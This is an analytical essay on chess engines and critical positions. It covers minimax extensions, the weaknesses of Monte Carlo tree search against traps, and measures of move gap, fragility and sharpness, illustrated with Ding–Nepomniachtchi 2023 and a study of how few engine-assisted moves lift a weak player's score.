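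Ideally, each pair of a forcing move and its forced reply would add two plies to the search, so that the pair uses up none of the normal depth. But Campbell and colleagues found that this almost always made the search grow out of control, because even a forced move has legal alternatives that the program must refute. Deep Blue gave many pairs a smaller extension, such as 1.75 plies, as credit that accumulated until there were several pairs in the same line. The selective search typically took two plies off the depth to which the machine could search every move, but that depth still averaged about 12 plies in three minutes.

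A *singular extension* is a general way to detect that a player has little choice. The best move in a position is singular if the move gap between it and the second-best move is larger than a set margin. Measuring the gap exactly would require a full search of every alternative. Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* describes a shortcut in which the program runs a shallower search that only checks whether any alternative comes within the margin. If none does, the program searches the singular move again to a greater depth.

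The idea goes back to a 1986 computer tournament game between the programs Bebe and Lachex. The game entered a long line in which each side had only one good move at every turn, and neither program could tell who would win until Bebe was suddenly lost. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) then built singular extensions into their program ChipTest. They credit this technique, more than the program's speed, for its win in the 1987 North American computer championship. That is the designers' own assessment, but other programmers kept the idea, and Stockfish adopted a version in 2009.

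Singular extensions can also miss a trap, because they depend on a shallower search to show that one move is clearly better than the rest. If g6 and Kh8 look equally good at that depth, neither move is singular and the program does not extend the search.

### Why sampling worked in Go before it worked in chess

All these methods build on minimax, which assumes that each side picks its best move and passes the resulting value back up the tree. *Learning to Play* notes that minimax programs covered every move because a deep attack may lie behind a harmless-looking one. Go has too many moves for this, and programmers also lacked a good evaluation function. From 2006, they made rapid progress with Monte Carlo tree search, which searches only some moves and estimates values by sampling.

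The form that Ramanujan and colleagues studied is UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees. It repeatedly plays through the tree, choosing at each position the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the average result of move a so far, n(s) is the number of visits to the position, and n(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has tried less often, and the constant c sets its size. When the basic version reaches a new position, it plays random moves to the end of the game and includes the result in the average for each move that led to that position.

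A search that scores moves by averaging simulated games is slow to find traps. Suppose a mistake allows mate in three, and at each turn only one of the opponent's 30 legal moves is right. Random play finds all three moves with probability 1/30³, or 1 in 27,000. If the other continuations are roughly level, the mistake gets an average near 0 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, although its true value is −1. UCT gradually concentrates on replies that have done well, so with unlimited time its averages approach the minimax values. But until it samples the mate, its averages give little basis for preferring the first mating move to the 29 other replies.

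*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* shows this in experiments. Ramanujan and colleagues let UCT examine as many positions as minimax would need to find the trap, using one board for each level. The correct value for every trap move in the table below is −1.

| Trap level | UCT's value for the best move (chosen by minimax) | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
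| 3 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

They next ran UCT from the trap positions themselves, with ten times the effort that minimax needed. It solved the level-3 trap. At levels 5 and 7 its estimates stayed above −0.15, although it found the level-7 win in some runs. On the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95 per cent of its time more than 7 plies deep, in lines that didn't matter.

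Even after UCT finds a win, its average takes time to recover. If a move has averaged v over N visits and every later visit is a win, the number of extra visits needed to raise the average to τ is

$$N\,\frac{\tau - v}{1 - \tau}$$

A move with an average of 0 after 1,000 visits needs another 2,333 straight wins to reach 0.7. The opponent's choices add to the delay, because in a tree with two moves at each turn, a winning strategy d plies deep has to cover $2^{d/2}$ paths, and the search has to find the win in each.

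Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that UCT did well in Go and badly in chess because the games have different search spaces. A chess game can end abruptly because of what happens to the king in a small part of the board, whereas a Go game depends on territory across the whole board. In Go, one line is therefore very unlikely to end the game at once while a neighbouring line continues for dozens of moves. When outcomes change gradually from one line to the next, an average over many lines is a reasonable guide to the best one.

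They tested whether evaluation quality could explain the difference instead. Replacing UCT's random games with GNU Chess's evaluation made it much stronger, but even with 50,000 iterations it played only about as well as a 2-ply minimax search using the same evaluation. This is their best evidence that chess itself was the obstacle.

The test isn't conclusive, partly because of how they scaled the scores. They scaled GNU Chess's evaluations to between −1 and 1, taking 6,500 as the maximum. If a pawn counts for about 100 on the original scale, losing a rook changes the scaled value by only 0.08. With their exploration constant c of 0.4, a move tried 33 times in 1,000 visits gets a bonus of about 0.18, so UCT would keep returning to moves that lose a rook. They did try other scalings, including S-shaped ones, but none worked better.

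UCT also beat minimax in chess when neither had any chess knowledge. UCT scored 74, 94 and 96 per cent against minimax searches of 2, 4 and 6 plies, which evaluated each unfinished position by playing a single random game from it. Traps were just as common in those games, so traps alone don't make sampling the worse method.

Neither paper counts traps in Go, so the argument about Go rests on reasoning alone. The strict definition of a trap excludes most sudden disasters in Go because the game has no checkmate. But Go does have soft traps, since a player can lose a large group of stones to a forcing sequence such as a ladder. The two games probably do differ, but by less than the comparison of strict traps suggests.

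### What trained networks changed

In 2017, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which plays chess using Monte Carlo tree search and averages values much as UCT does. *Search-contempt* (2025) says AlphaZero uses the same search algorithm as its Go-playing predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. In 100 games against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It used neither quiescence search nor singular extensions, and it examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

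AlphaZero replaces random games with a neural network trained on games against itself. For each position, the network estimates the expected result and assigns a probability to every move. The search favours moves with high probabilities, so it doesn't have to find each refutation by chance. In the mate-in-three example, if the network gives each correct move a probability of 0.6, sampling from those probabilities finds the whole mate 22 per cent of the time, compared with 1 in 27,000 for random play.

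Silver and colleagues also argue that averaging suits a neural network because errors in the network's estimates tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas minimax can pass the largest error to the top of the tree.

The match did not compare search methods alone, because the programs also ran on different hardware and evaluated positions differently. But Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's published method, has since competed with the strongest versions of Stockfish, so sampling can clearly work in chess. The argument from search spaces explains why sampling failed without good guidance, and a trained network can supply much of that guidance.

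Traps remain a weakness when the network gives the refutation a low probability. If the first move of the same mate is a queen sacrifice that the network gives a probability of 0.01, the chance of sampling the whole line falls from 22 per cent to 0.4 per cent. In *Search traps in MCTS and chess*, a forum thread from December 2017, the engine programmer Daniel Shawul reported this kind of difficulty with his own programs, which took a long time to explore lines that began with a sacrifice. They didn't use random playouts, which another programmer blamed for the problem. Shawul got better results by passing back minimax values instead of averages.

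*Learning to Play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes a similar limit in a network-guided program for crazyhouse, a form of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Tactics matter even more in crazyhouse than in chess, and one missed tactic usually decides a game between engines. The program was generally slower than minimax engines at solving tactical positions when the solution didn't fit the patterns its network had learned.

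## Ding against Nepomniachtchi, 2023: measuring a critical position with an engine

A short trap rarely decides a world championship game. The mistakes are smaller, and measuring them requires an engine. In game 2 of the 2023 match in Astana, Ding Liren lost with White to Ian Nepomniachtchi in 29 moves. In *Statistical analysis of chess games*, the physicist Marc Barthelemy (2023) identifies White's 13th move as a *tipping point*, a position where the choice of move largely determines the result.

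Stockfish's best move there was 13.dxc5, a pawn capture, evaluated at +19 centipawns. Its second-best was 13.b3 at −58, which makes the move gap 77. Barthelemy puts a typical gap at around 10. Ding instead played 13.e4, which Stockfish evaluated at −65.

Nepomniachtchi replied 13...c4, pushing the pawn that White could have captured and attacking the bishop on d3. The same pawn advanced again on move 26, clearing the way for its neighbour, which was one square from promotion when Ding resigned. Someone could understandably trace the defeat back to move 13.

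### What the 84 centipawns were worth

Ding's move was 84 centipawns worse than 13.dxc5. On the Lichess curve, it lowered White's winning chances by about 8 percentage points, from 51.7% to 44.0%. Lichess would label this an inaccuracy at most, and on one reading of its cut-offs the drop is too small to count as one.

The steeper curve that jk_182 fitted to grandmaster games is probably a better guide here. On that curve, White's expected score falls by about 16 points, from 53.6 to 38.0 per cent. A player with an expected score of 38 per cent might win 10 games out of 100, draw 56 and lose 34, so a draw could still have been the most likely result.

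Ding scored 0, so his expected score fell by 53.6 points from move 13 to the end. The move 13.e4 accounts for 29 per cent of that fall on the grandmaster curve and 15 per cent on the Lichess curve. Most of the fall came during the next sixteen moves.

The move 13.e4 may have turned a theoretical draw into a theoretical loss, but −65 is weak evidence for this, because engines give similar evaluations to many positions that end in draws. The numbers support calling 13.e4 a significant mistake and the largest single step that Barthelemy identifies in this game, but they don't show that it decided the result.

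The 84-centipawn loss is also measured against the engine's choice, which may not be the move Ding would otherwise have played. If his alternative was 13.b3, then 13.e4 was 7 centipawns worse, or 0.6 points on the Lichess curve. Barthelemy ran Stockfish to depths between 20 and 30, and a difference that small could easily disappear or change sign at another depth. The position was critical because 13.dxc5 was so much better than every other move, but the choice between the next-best moves, 13.b3 and 13.e4, hardly mattered once White had missed it.

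### Quiet and volatile stretches

Barthelemy calculated the gap, Δ, at every half-move of a game. Games tend to alternate between quiet and volatile regimes. In a quiet regime, the gap is small and changes little between half-moves, so the player usually has a choice of moves. In a volatile regime, the gap is often large and changes sharply. Barthelemy places the tipping point where a quiet regime becomes volatile, which he detects from the standard deviation of Δ. White's and Black's gaps rise and fall together, so a volatile stretch is usually dangerous for both players.

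Many of the largest gaps are trivial, though. In a 1963 game between Pal Benko and Paul Keres, the first large gap came after White captured a knight with 9.Nxe4. Black had to recapture or stay a piece down. Any club player would recapture without much thought, so the position was hardly critical in practice.

A gap measures how much a player loses by missing the best move, but not how likely the player is to miss it. Suppose that failing to recapture loses 25 percentage points and a strong player fails to do so once in 200 times. The average loss is then 0.125 points. If the same player misses a move like 13.dxc5 two times in five and loses 7 points each time, the average loss is 2.8 points, which is more than twenty times as large even though the gap is smaller.

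Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, faced the same difficulty when they had one program teach another by suggesting a limited number of actions. Even if the teacher saved its advice for situations where the choice mattered most, the advice could be wasted, because the student might have been about to choose the right action anyway. One of their remedies was to make the student announce its intended action first.

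Two later positions from Benko against Keres are more interesting. On move 16, exchanging bishops was about 100 centipawns better than Black's next option. The knight move 24...Ng6 was 140 centipawns better than exchanging queens. Barthelemy calls the knight move surprising and treats it as the turning point. The grandmaster Iossif Dorfman, who wrote a book on recognising critical positions, also describes this part of the game as critical.

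Keres found 24...Ng6 and went on to win. Playing the best move can't improve an engine's evaluation unless the engine had overlooked something. If the game turned in Black's favour around this point, the more likely cause is a mistake by White on the previous half-move, such as 24.Qe4. The large gap on Black's turn shows that Black could have lost the advantage with a different move.

Dorfman defines a critical position without an engine, as one where pieces can be exchanged, the pawn structure can change, or a forced series of moves has just ended. The position before White's 13th move in Astana qualifies because 13.dxc5 would have changed the pawn structure. But an exchange is possible in a large share of middlegame positions, so the definition probably includes far too many. Barthelemy mentions a correlation between Dorfman's critical points and his own tipping points in a preliminary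 analysis, but gives no figures.

Chacoma and Billoni calculated the same gap for 3,000 games from world and European championships. The average gap grew by about 1.4 centipawns per move up to move 40. After that, it shrank for the losing side because its decisions no longer made much difference. After about move 10, the eventual winners found the best move more than 90 per cent of the time when the gap was above average. Players of all levels were more accurate when the gap was large. Obvious recaptures could explain part of this, if the sample includes them.

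They also simulated games of random legal moves. The average gap in these games was up to four times as large as in the championship games, and amateur games fell in between. Chacoma and Billoni suggest that good players deliberately leave their opponents with small gaps because people miss the best move more often in such positions. This is doubtful because missing the best move does very little harm when the second-best is nearly as good. A simpler explanation is that weak and random players leave pieces undefended, which gives the opponent one move that is far better than the rest.

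### Most of the total gap comes from a few positions

To see how common large gaps are, Barthelemy took about 100 human games from the 2021 World Rapid and Blitz Championships and about 100 games between top engines. He removed the exchanges that usually force a recapture. The remaining gaps roughly followed a power law,

$$P(\Delta) \propto \Delta^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.84$$

for humans and engines alike, and for White and Black.

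Under this law, multiplying both ends of a range of gaps by ten gives a range with about one-seventh as many positions. Their gaps are about ten times as large, so together they contribute more to the total. The following figures assume that the law holds exactly from 1 to 1,000 centipawns, limits chosen here for illustration.

| Gap in centipawns | Share of positions | Share of the total gap |
|---|---|---|
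| 1 to 10 | 86% | 22% |
| 10 to 100 | 12% | 32% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2% | 46% |

In a game with 80 half-moves, one or two positions would account for nearly half of the total. The median gap would be about 2 centipawns and the average about 11. The top tenth of positions holds 73 per cent of the total under this law, but would hold only 33 per cent if the gaps followed an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail.

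The exponent is uncertain. Each of Barthelemy's curves is based on perhaps 4,000 positions, of which only about 70 would have a gap above 100 centipawns if the law is right. Those positions come from about 100 games, often from the same volatile stretch, so they are not independent. The fit has an r² of 0.99, but straight-line fits on logarithmic axes often reach that value even when the data follow some other distribution.

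Chacoma and Billoni used the maximum-likelihood method, which is generally more reliable for such data, and got an exponent of 1.35 for the winners of the championship games they studied. The power law broke off at about 1,000 centipawns. With their exponent and the same limits as in the table, 12 per cent of positions would have gaps above 100 centipawns, or about ten positions per game instead of one or two. Those positions would hold 78 per cent of the total gap. With either exponent, a minority of positions holds most of the total gap, but that minority is considerably larger with theirs.

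A large centipawn gap between the best and second-best moves need not affect the result. If the best move leaves White at +2000 centipawns and the second-best at +1000, White's winning chances differ by only 2.4 percentage points on the Lichess curve. Ding's gap of 77 centipawns corresponded to a difference of 7.1 points. Some of the largest values in the tail therefore probably come from positions in which one player was already winning. Chacoma and Billoni found a small cluster of gaps around 5,000 centipawns that disappeared when they looked only at the first 40 moves.

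Converting both evaluations to expected scores before subtracting solves most of this problem, because no gap can then exceed 1. A program can also use the gap to decide when to insert a strong move into a weaker player's game.

### Four ways to summarise a list of moves

Barthelemy compares the best move with the second-best. Researchers in reinforcement learning have asked the same question about programs that play video games or control robots, and they have answered it with several other formulas. Suppose a player has ten legal moves with these expected scores:

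0.60, 0.58, 0.52, 0.50, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0, 0

The average is 0.35. Whether the position looks critical depends on the summary.

| Summary | Value | Replacement for which this is the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus second-best | 0.02 | The best of the other moves |
| Best minus average | 0.25 | A random legal move, possibly the same one |
| Best minus worst | 0.60 | The worst legal move |
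| Variance | 0.050 | None |

The last column assumes that the player's normal move is the best one.

*I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the comparison of best and second-best in the baseline for its own method of summarising how programs behave, and credits Huber and colleagues with the idea. The comparison is the right measure for a player who always rejects bad moves but sometimes picks the weaker of two good ones. In the example, such a player loses almost nothing, but one who sometimes overlooks a mate could lose much more.

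Torrey and Taylor used the difference between the best and worst actions to decide when advice was worth giving, and they trace the formula to work by Clouse. Amir and Amir adopted it in 2018 for HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects the most important moments of a program's play to show to people. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline.

In chess, the difference between the best and worst moves would be large in almost every position, because there is nearly always some way to give away the queen. This measure can be misleading even in simpler games. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies it to a small version of Pac-Man and gets high importance when Pac-Man is right next to food. Eating the food is much better than walking away from it, but that choice is as obvious as a simple recapture in chess. Best minus worst is still the right measure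 if an opponent or a fault in the program could force the worst possible move.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) compare the best action with the average of all actions in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They define a critical state as one where acting randomly produces a much worse result than acting optimally. They want to show people how a robot behaves in such states so that people can judge whether to trust it. In the example, the average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.28 if the replacement must differ from the best move.

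When the values of the actions are not available, Huang and colleagues use the robot's policy instead. They treat a state as critical if the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. They found the values more reliable in practice. A weak chess player's policy could be badly wrong, since a beginner who always attacks the queen with 3...Nf6 in the scholar's mate opening strongly prefers the losing move.

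Variance measures how widely the values are spread around their average. Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, describe criticality as proportional to the variance of the values under optimal play. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, calculate the variance treating every action as equally likely. In a maze divided by a line of cliffs with a single gap, they found that the variance was highest in the gap, where a wrong step ends the attempt. A program that usually took its best-known action in high-variance states, and explored more freely elsewhere, learned the shortest path in a median of 6,450 steps instead of 22,815.

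Variance helps find positions where the choice of move matters, but it doesn't distinguish a rare opportunity from a rare blunder. If nine of a position's ten moves score 0.5, the variance is 0.0225 and the difference between best and worst is 0.5, whether the tenth move wins or loses. Replacing the best move with a random alternative lowers the score by 0.5 if the tenth move wins, but by only about 0.06 on average if it loses. The difference between the best and second-best moves separates the two cases even more clearly, at 0.5 and 0.

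### Which moves an alteration can produce

The four summaries disagree because each gives different weight to the possible replacements. With q(a) again standing for the probability that an alteration produces move a, the expected cost is

$$\sum_a q(a)\,\bigl[Q(s,a_0) - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

Setting q to 1 for the second-best move, to 1 for the worst move or to the same value for every move gives three of the four summaries. A real alteration will usually lie between these settings. If a distracted player chooses the 0.58 move 70 per cent of the time, the 0.52 move 20 per cent and a tempting move worth 0 the remaining 10 per cent, the average loss in value is 0.09, which is not close to any of the summaries in the table.

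In *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2022) make a similar point about a car on a straight, empty road. A sharp turn into a wall would be disastrous, but most actions are harmless, so the plain variance may be low. They propose weighting the actions by how likely the driver is to take them. Criticality then depends on the policy as well as the situation. For example, a chance at a long-range basketball shot matters more to a professional than to a novice who would probably miss.

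A player can score low on any of these measures and still be in danger. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) describes a self-driving car that is about to crash whatever it does. The formula doesn't mark this state as critical, because the best action is hardly better than the average one. It does mark a car that is following another at a safe distance with traffic on both sides, because changing lanes or accelerating would cause a collision. Both results are wrong if the aim is to find danger, but reasonable if the aim is to measure how much worse an altered action would make the outcome. A hopeless chess position also gets a low value, because the best move is hardly better than the others.

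All these formulas rely on estimated values, which can be wrong. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the loss directly. They run a program normally from some moment in a game, then rerun it many times from the same moment with the next n actions chosen at random. They call the average drop in reward true criticality. For n = 1 and a program that always takes its best action, this equals best minus average.

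Replaying every moment is too slow during a game, so Grushin and colleagues use it to calibrate a faster measure. They use the faster measure to estimate a safety margin, the number of random actions a program can take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47 per cent of one program's losses fell within the lowest 5 per cent of safety margins. A supervisor can therefore find many of the critical moments even with an imperfect measure. Grushin and colleagues also observe that earlier evaluations concentrated on false alarms and tended to leave out critical moments that a measure had missed.

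Replaying the game can also show that a deviation has little lasting effect. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), which presents a method for comparing alternative actions, reports an attempt to select states by differences in action value. The programs studied tended to return to their original path after a single changed action, which left the two versions almost identical. A chess player can't take a move back but can sometimes make up for a wasted one, such as 3...h6 in the Italian Game.

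For Ding's 13th move, the equivalent test would have players of similar strength finish the game many times, with half the games starting after 13.dxc5 and half after 13.e4. With 500 games from each position and typical numbers of draws, a true difference of 8 or 16 percentage points would probably show up clearly. Programs that imitate strong human players could provide a rough answer, since world championship contenders won't play 1,000 such games.

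### Fragility

An engine has to search thousands or millions of positions to calculate a gap. Barthelemy (2024), in *Fragility of Chess positions*, looks for critical positions using only the arrangement of the pieces. He builds a network by drawing an arrow from each piece to every enemy piece it can capture and every friendly piece it defends. Capturing a piece that connects many others in this network could set off a series of exchanges.

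The measure of connection is *betweenness centrality*. For a piece p in a position with n pieces, counting pawns and kings, it is

$$g(p) = \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)} \sum_{s \neq p \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(p)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest chains of arrows from piece s to piece t, and $\sigma_{st}(p)$ is the number of those chains that pass through p. The fragility score adds up this quantity for every piece under attack:

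$$F = \sum_p g(p)\,a(p)$$

where a(p) is 1 if an enemy piece attacks p and 0 otherwise.

Suppose only five pieces remain. A white rook attacks a black knight, the knight defends a black pawn, and the kings are too far away to attack or defend anything. The only chain with a piece in the middle runs from the rook through the knight to the pawn, so g is 1/12 for the knight and F is about 0.08. If the rook also attacks the pawn directly, the shortest chain between them no longer passes through the knight and F drops to 0, even though two black pieces are now under attack.

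The scholar's mate opening is a more serious problem for the score. After 1.e4 e5 2.Qh5 Nc6 3.Bc4, White attacks the black pawns on e5, f7 and h7, and Black attacks nothing. None of the three pawns attacks or defends another piece, so no chain passes through them and F is 0. Yet 3...Nf6, a natural move, loses at once. F becomes positive only after this mistake, because the knight now attacks White's queen, which is connected to several other pieces. F is designed to detect the potential for exchanges, and it has no term for the value of a piece, the safety of the king or whose turn it is.

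Barthelemy calculated F throughout 20,685 games, nearly all played by leading players from Paul Morphy to Magnus Carlsen, and a few hundred by Stockfish. F typically peaked around half-move 32, roughly 30 per cent of the way through the game. At the peak, the most connected piece under attack was a pawn in about 60 per cent of games and a knight in about 20 per cent.

When he aligned the games at their fragility peaks and averaged them, the curves for different players were almost the same. Fragility rose over about 8 moves and fell over about 15, with a slower decline in Stockfish's games. Part of this pattern comes from the method, since aligning any fluctuating curves at their highest points produces a peak in the average. Applying the same procedure to games of random legal moves would show how much of the shape is specific to skilled play.

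Individual games give mixed support. In a 2022 game between Mchedlishvili and Van Foreest, Black offered a rook for a knight with 24...Rd4, and F reached its maximum as soon as White accepted. Barthelemy also compares the peaks with celebrated moves in games from a Chess.com list of the best ever played. In five of the nine games in his table, the peak comes within three half-moves of a celebrated move. In three others it is 10, 14 and 28 half-moves away. The entry for the ninth, Morphy's game at the Paris Opera, must be an error, because it puts the peak at half-move 39 of a game that lasted 33 half-moves.

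Celebrated moves are also an odd standard for this purpose. People admire moves that are beautiful or hard to find, and such a move may come when the game is already won.

### Testing whether the peak is a turning point

Barthelemy's main evidence that the peak matters comes from 1,000 games, 100 for each of ten players. Before the peak, Stockfish's evaluations averaged about 30 centipawns, with a spread of about 70. Large evaluations for either side mostly appeared after it. He concludes that the moves after the peak can decide the game.

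But evaluations spread out in any game that starts level and ends in a win for one side. To see how much of the effect this could explain, suppose the evaluation starts at 0 and moves up or down by 17 centipawns at random after each half-move. Over the first 32 half-moves, the spread is 69 centipawns, about the same as Barthelemy's figure. From half-move 33 to half-move 100 it is 139, about twice as large, although no half-move in this model is more important than any other.

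Real evaluations probably spread even faster. Chacoma and Billoni cite a study by Ribeiro and colleagues in which White's advantage hardly spread early in the game, then spread faster than a random walk would. Splitting such games at around move 16 would give small evaluations before the split and large ones after it, whatever happened on the board.

A fair test needs a comparison group. One option is to divide each game at the move where fragility peaked in a different game, so that the divisions come equally early but are unrelated to the fragility of the game being divided. If the real peaks mark turning points, evaluations should spread faster just after them than after the borrowed ones. A better test would compare positions from the same stage of the game that have similar evaluations but different fragility scores, and measure how often the next few moves lose a lot of expected score.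 Barthelemy reports neither comparison. His results are compatible with fragility being a useful warning, but also with it mostly indicating that the opening is over.

### Sharpness

Another approach uses Leela Chess Zero's separate estimates of the probability of a win, a draw and a loss. A position with probabilities of 5, 90 and 5 per cent has an expected score of 0.5, and so does one with 45, 10 and 45 per cent. Chess players would call the second position much sharper, meaning that either side could easily win.

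*Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*, by ChessEngineLab, combines these probabilities into a single score using a formula from one of Leela's developers. The score is 0 for a certain draw and rises as winning and losing both become more likely. Removing the queens and rooks from one level position lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.16, which fits the usual view that exchanges make a game calmer.

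The sharpness score is most useful for separating positions with the same evaluation. In a 2021 game between Fabiano Caruana and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, White was a piece and three pawns down, but Black had serious trouble getting pieces into play. Stockfish evaluated the position at about −0.5 pawns, and the sharpness score was 1.8. ChessEngineLab compares it with another position that Stockfish also evaluated at about −0.5, where the score was only 0.14.

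The evaluation of Ding's position after 13.e4, −65 centipawns, was similar to those of the other two positions. If Ding's position resembled the first, either player could still have gone badly wrong, and Black's small advantage was a poor guide to the result. If it resembled the second, White probably faced a long defence with a good chance of a draw. The centipawn figure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

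ChessEngineLab's evidence is a few selected positions and a ranking of openings that mostly matched the blogger's own impression. The King's Gambit was the sharpest of the 1.e4 openings examined. The evidence includes no test of whether people make more serious mistakes when the score is high.

Sharpness also differs from criticality because the probabilities already account for the moves that a strong engine would choose. Suppose a player can force a draw with one precise series of checks and loses after anything else. Leela may estimate the chance of a draw at nearly 100 per cent, which makes the sharpness score close to 0. But the gap between the best and second-best moves is half a point, the largest possible in a drawn position, and a person who overlooks the first check will lose.

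## One strong move added to games between weaker players

An engine's evaluations can suggest where a different move would matter. A direct test changes a move and plays the game out many times, using two copies of a program because world championship contenders won't do this. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measures how much a chess player gains by cheating only a few times in a game, using a million games for each average score.

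The question matters in practice because cheats who rarely consult an engine are harder to catch. Detection methods often rely on finding many excellent moves that a person would be unlikely to see. Chess.com, a popular chess website, closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules.

In Keren's games, White and Black are both copies of Stockfish set to an Elo rating of 1500, roughly that of a person who is no longer a beginner. A third copy, set to 3190 and stronger than the world champion, may replace a few of White's moves. The weaker copies make all the other moves, so any improvement in White's average score comes from the replacements.

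At reduced strength, Stockfish picks its moves partly at random. In a sample of 100,000 games, almost every game had a different position after White's tenth move, so the helper can't succeed by memorising a few common games.

### Random moments and chosen ones

Keren compared three ways to decide when the helper steps in. The first picks the moments at random. In the second, the helper steps in when its move would improve White's evaluation by at least a set amount. The third, here called the waiting rule, compares the gain from helping now with the gain expected from helping later. White's average scores were as follows.

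| Replacements allowed | Random moments | Threshold | Waiting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | |
| 5 | 0.585 | | |

Without help, White averaged between 0.51 and 0.515, so one replacement at a random moment made no useful difference. Even five random replacements helped less than one timed by the threshold rule. Raising White's average from 0.515 to 0.705 is equivalent to a gain of about 140 Elo points, and two replacements under the waiting rule are equivalent to about 255.

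White could gain at most 0.485, by winning every game. One replacement under the waiting rule gained 39 per cent of that, and two gained 63 per cent. This fits Barthelemy's measurements, in which a few positions accounted for much of the total gap. A replacement at a random move will usually improve little on what White would have played, and the game may end before that move is reached.

Oddly, the first random replacement adds nothing, while the second, third, fourth and fifth each add between 0.015 and 0.021. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because each average covers a million games. The rows may be mislabelled, since the series would be smooth if 0.512 were the score with no replacements, 0.533 the score with one, and so on. In that case, a random replacement adds about 0.02, roughly a ninth of what the waiting rule gains with one replacement.

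### Adjusting evaluations to weaker players

To choose its moment, the helper has to estimate what each move is worth to White. Stockfish can report how many games out of 1,000 it would expect White to win and draw from a position. If these numbers are w and d, White's expected score is

$$\frac{w + 0.5\,d}{1000}$$

According to Stockfish's documentation, these estimates come from games the program played against itself. Players rated 1500 will get different results from the same positions, because they often fail to exploit an advantage.

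Keren therefore adjusts the estimates to fit the results of games between the weaker players, with a separate adjustment for each move number. The method, isotonic regression, finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the engine's estimate rises. Suppose three groups of positions after move 20, all of equal size, have estimates of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74, and White's average results from them are 0.58, 0.64 and 0.61. The third result is lower than the second, so the method gives both groups their average, 0.625.

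The adjusted values vary more at move 30 than at move 5, because an early advantage does not reliably predict the winner between players of this strength. Keren reports that using the adjusted values substantially improved the results.

### The threshold rule

After each of Black's moves, the helper generates ten moves that the 1500-rated White might play and averages the adjusted values of the positions they lead to. It does the same for ten moves at its own strength. If the average for its own moves is higher by at least the threshold, it has White play the best of them.

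For a single replacement, the best threshold was 0.205. If White's likely moves average 0.47, the helper intervenes when its own moves average 0.68, a gain of 0.21, but not when they average 0.66, a gain of 0.19. The better move need not win anything immediately. In one position Keren shows, it guards against Black placing two rooks on the same column, which the weaker engine overlooked.

Unlike the move gap, this measure takes account of what the player is likely to do, so obvious recaptures hardly register. If $a^*$ is the helper's move and both values assume that the weaker players continue, the measure estimates

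$$Q(s, a^*) - V(s)$$

which is the advantage of the helper's move under the weaker player's policy.

Programs that teach other programs face the same difficulty. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) describe two ways to decide when to give advice. With *importance advising*, the teacher gives advice when the best action is worth much more than the worst. With *mistake correcting*, it gives advice in those situations only if the student has announced a wrong action. They point out that a person playing in real time can't be expected to announce each action first. Keren's helper avoids this problem by running a copy of the player to predict its likely action. Helping a person in the same way would require a program that predicts that person's moves.

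With more replacements, the helper does best to use the first one sooner. The best thresholds were 0.141 and 0.199 for two replacements, and 0.133, 0.147 and 0.193 for three. Each extra replacement adds less than the one before. The first raises White's score by 0.141, and the next three add 0.106, 0.076 and 0.069.

Finding the three thresholds took more than a month on a 32-core server, so Keren built a simulation that doesn't run an engine. For each move number, it draws a pair of adjusted values from stored games, one for a weak move and one for a strong move. When the difference reaches the threshold, the simulation adds the average improvement in the final score for a difference of that size at that stage of the game. Keren estimated these improvements from games in which the helper had stepped in at a random move.

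For three replacements, the simulation gave 0.835, very close to the 0.838 from real games. It also produced thresholds for four replacements in about five hours, and the engines scored 0.907 using them. The agreement is a little surprising because the simulation draws every move independently, while in a real game a player in trouble tends to stay in trouble. How often large differences occur at each stage probably matters more here than how they follow one another within a game.

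The exact thresholds are less reliable than the scores. The first threshold for four replacements is 0.154, higher than the 0.133 for three, although a helper with more replacements left should normally be less selective. Many combinations of thresholds probably score about equally well.

### Helping now or waiting

A fixed threshold is the same at move 12 and move 50, even though far fewer opportunities remain at move 50. Whether to use the only replacement now depends on the value of waiting, just as a house seller weighs an offer against the chance of a better one.

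Keren estimates two quantities. U(s) is the expected gain in White's final score from replacing the move now, with the weaker players continuing afterwards. V∞(s), read "V-infinity", is the expected gain from saving the replacement for the best later opportunity. The helper steps in if

$$U(s) \ge V_\infty(s) + \theta_1$$

where θ₁ (theta) is an adjustable margin.

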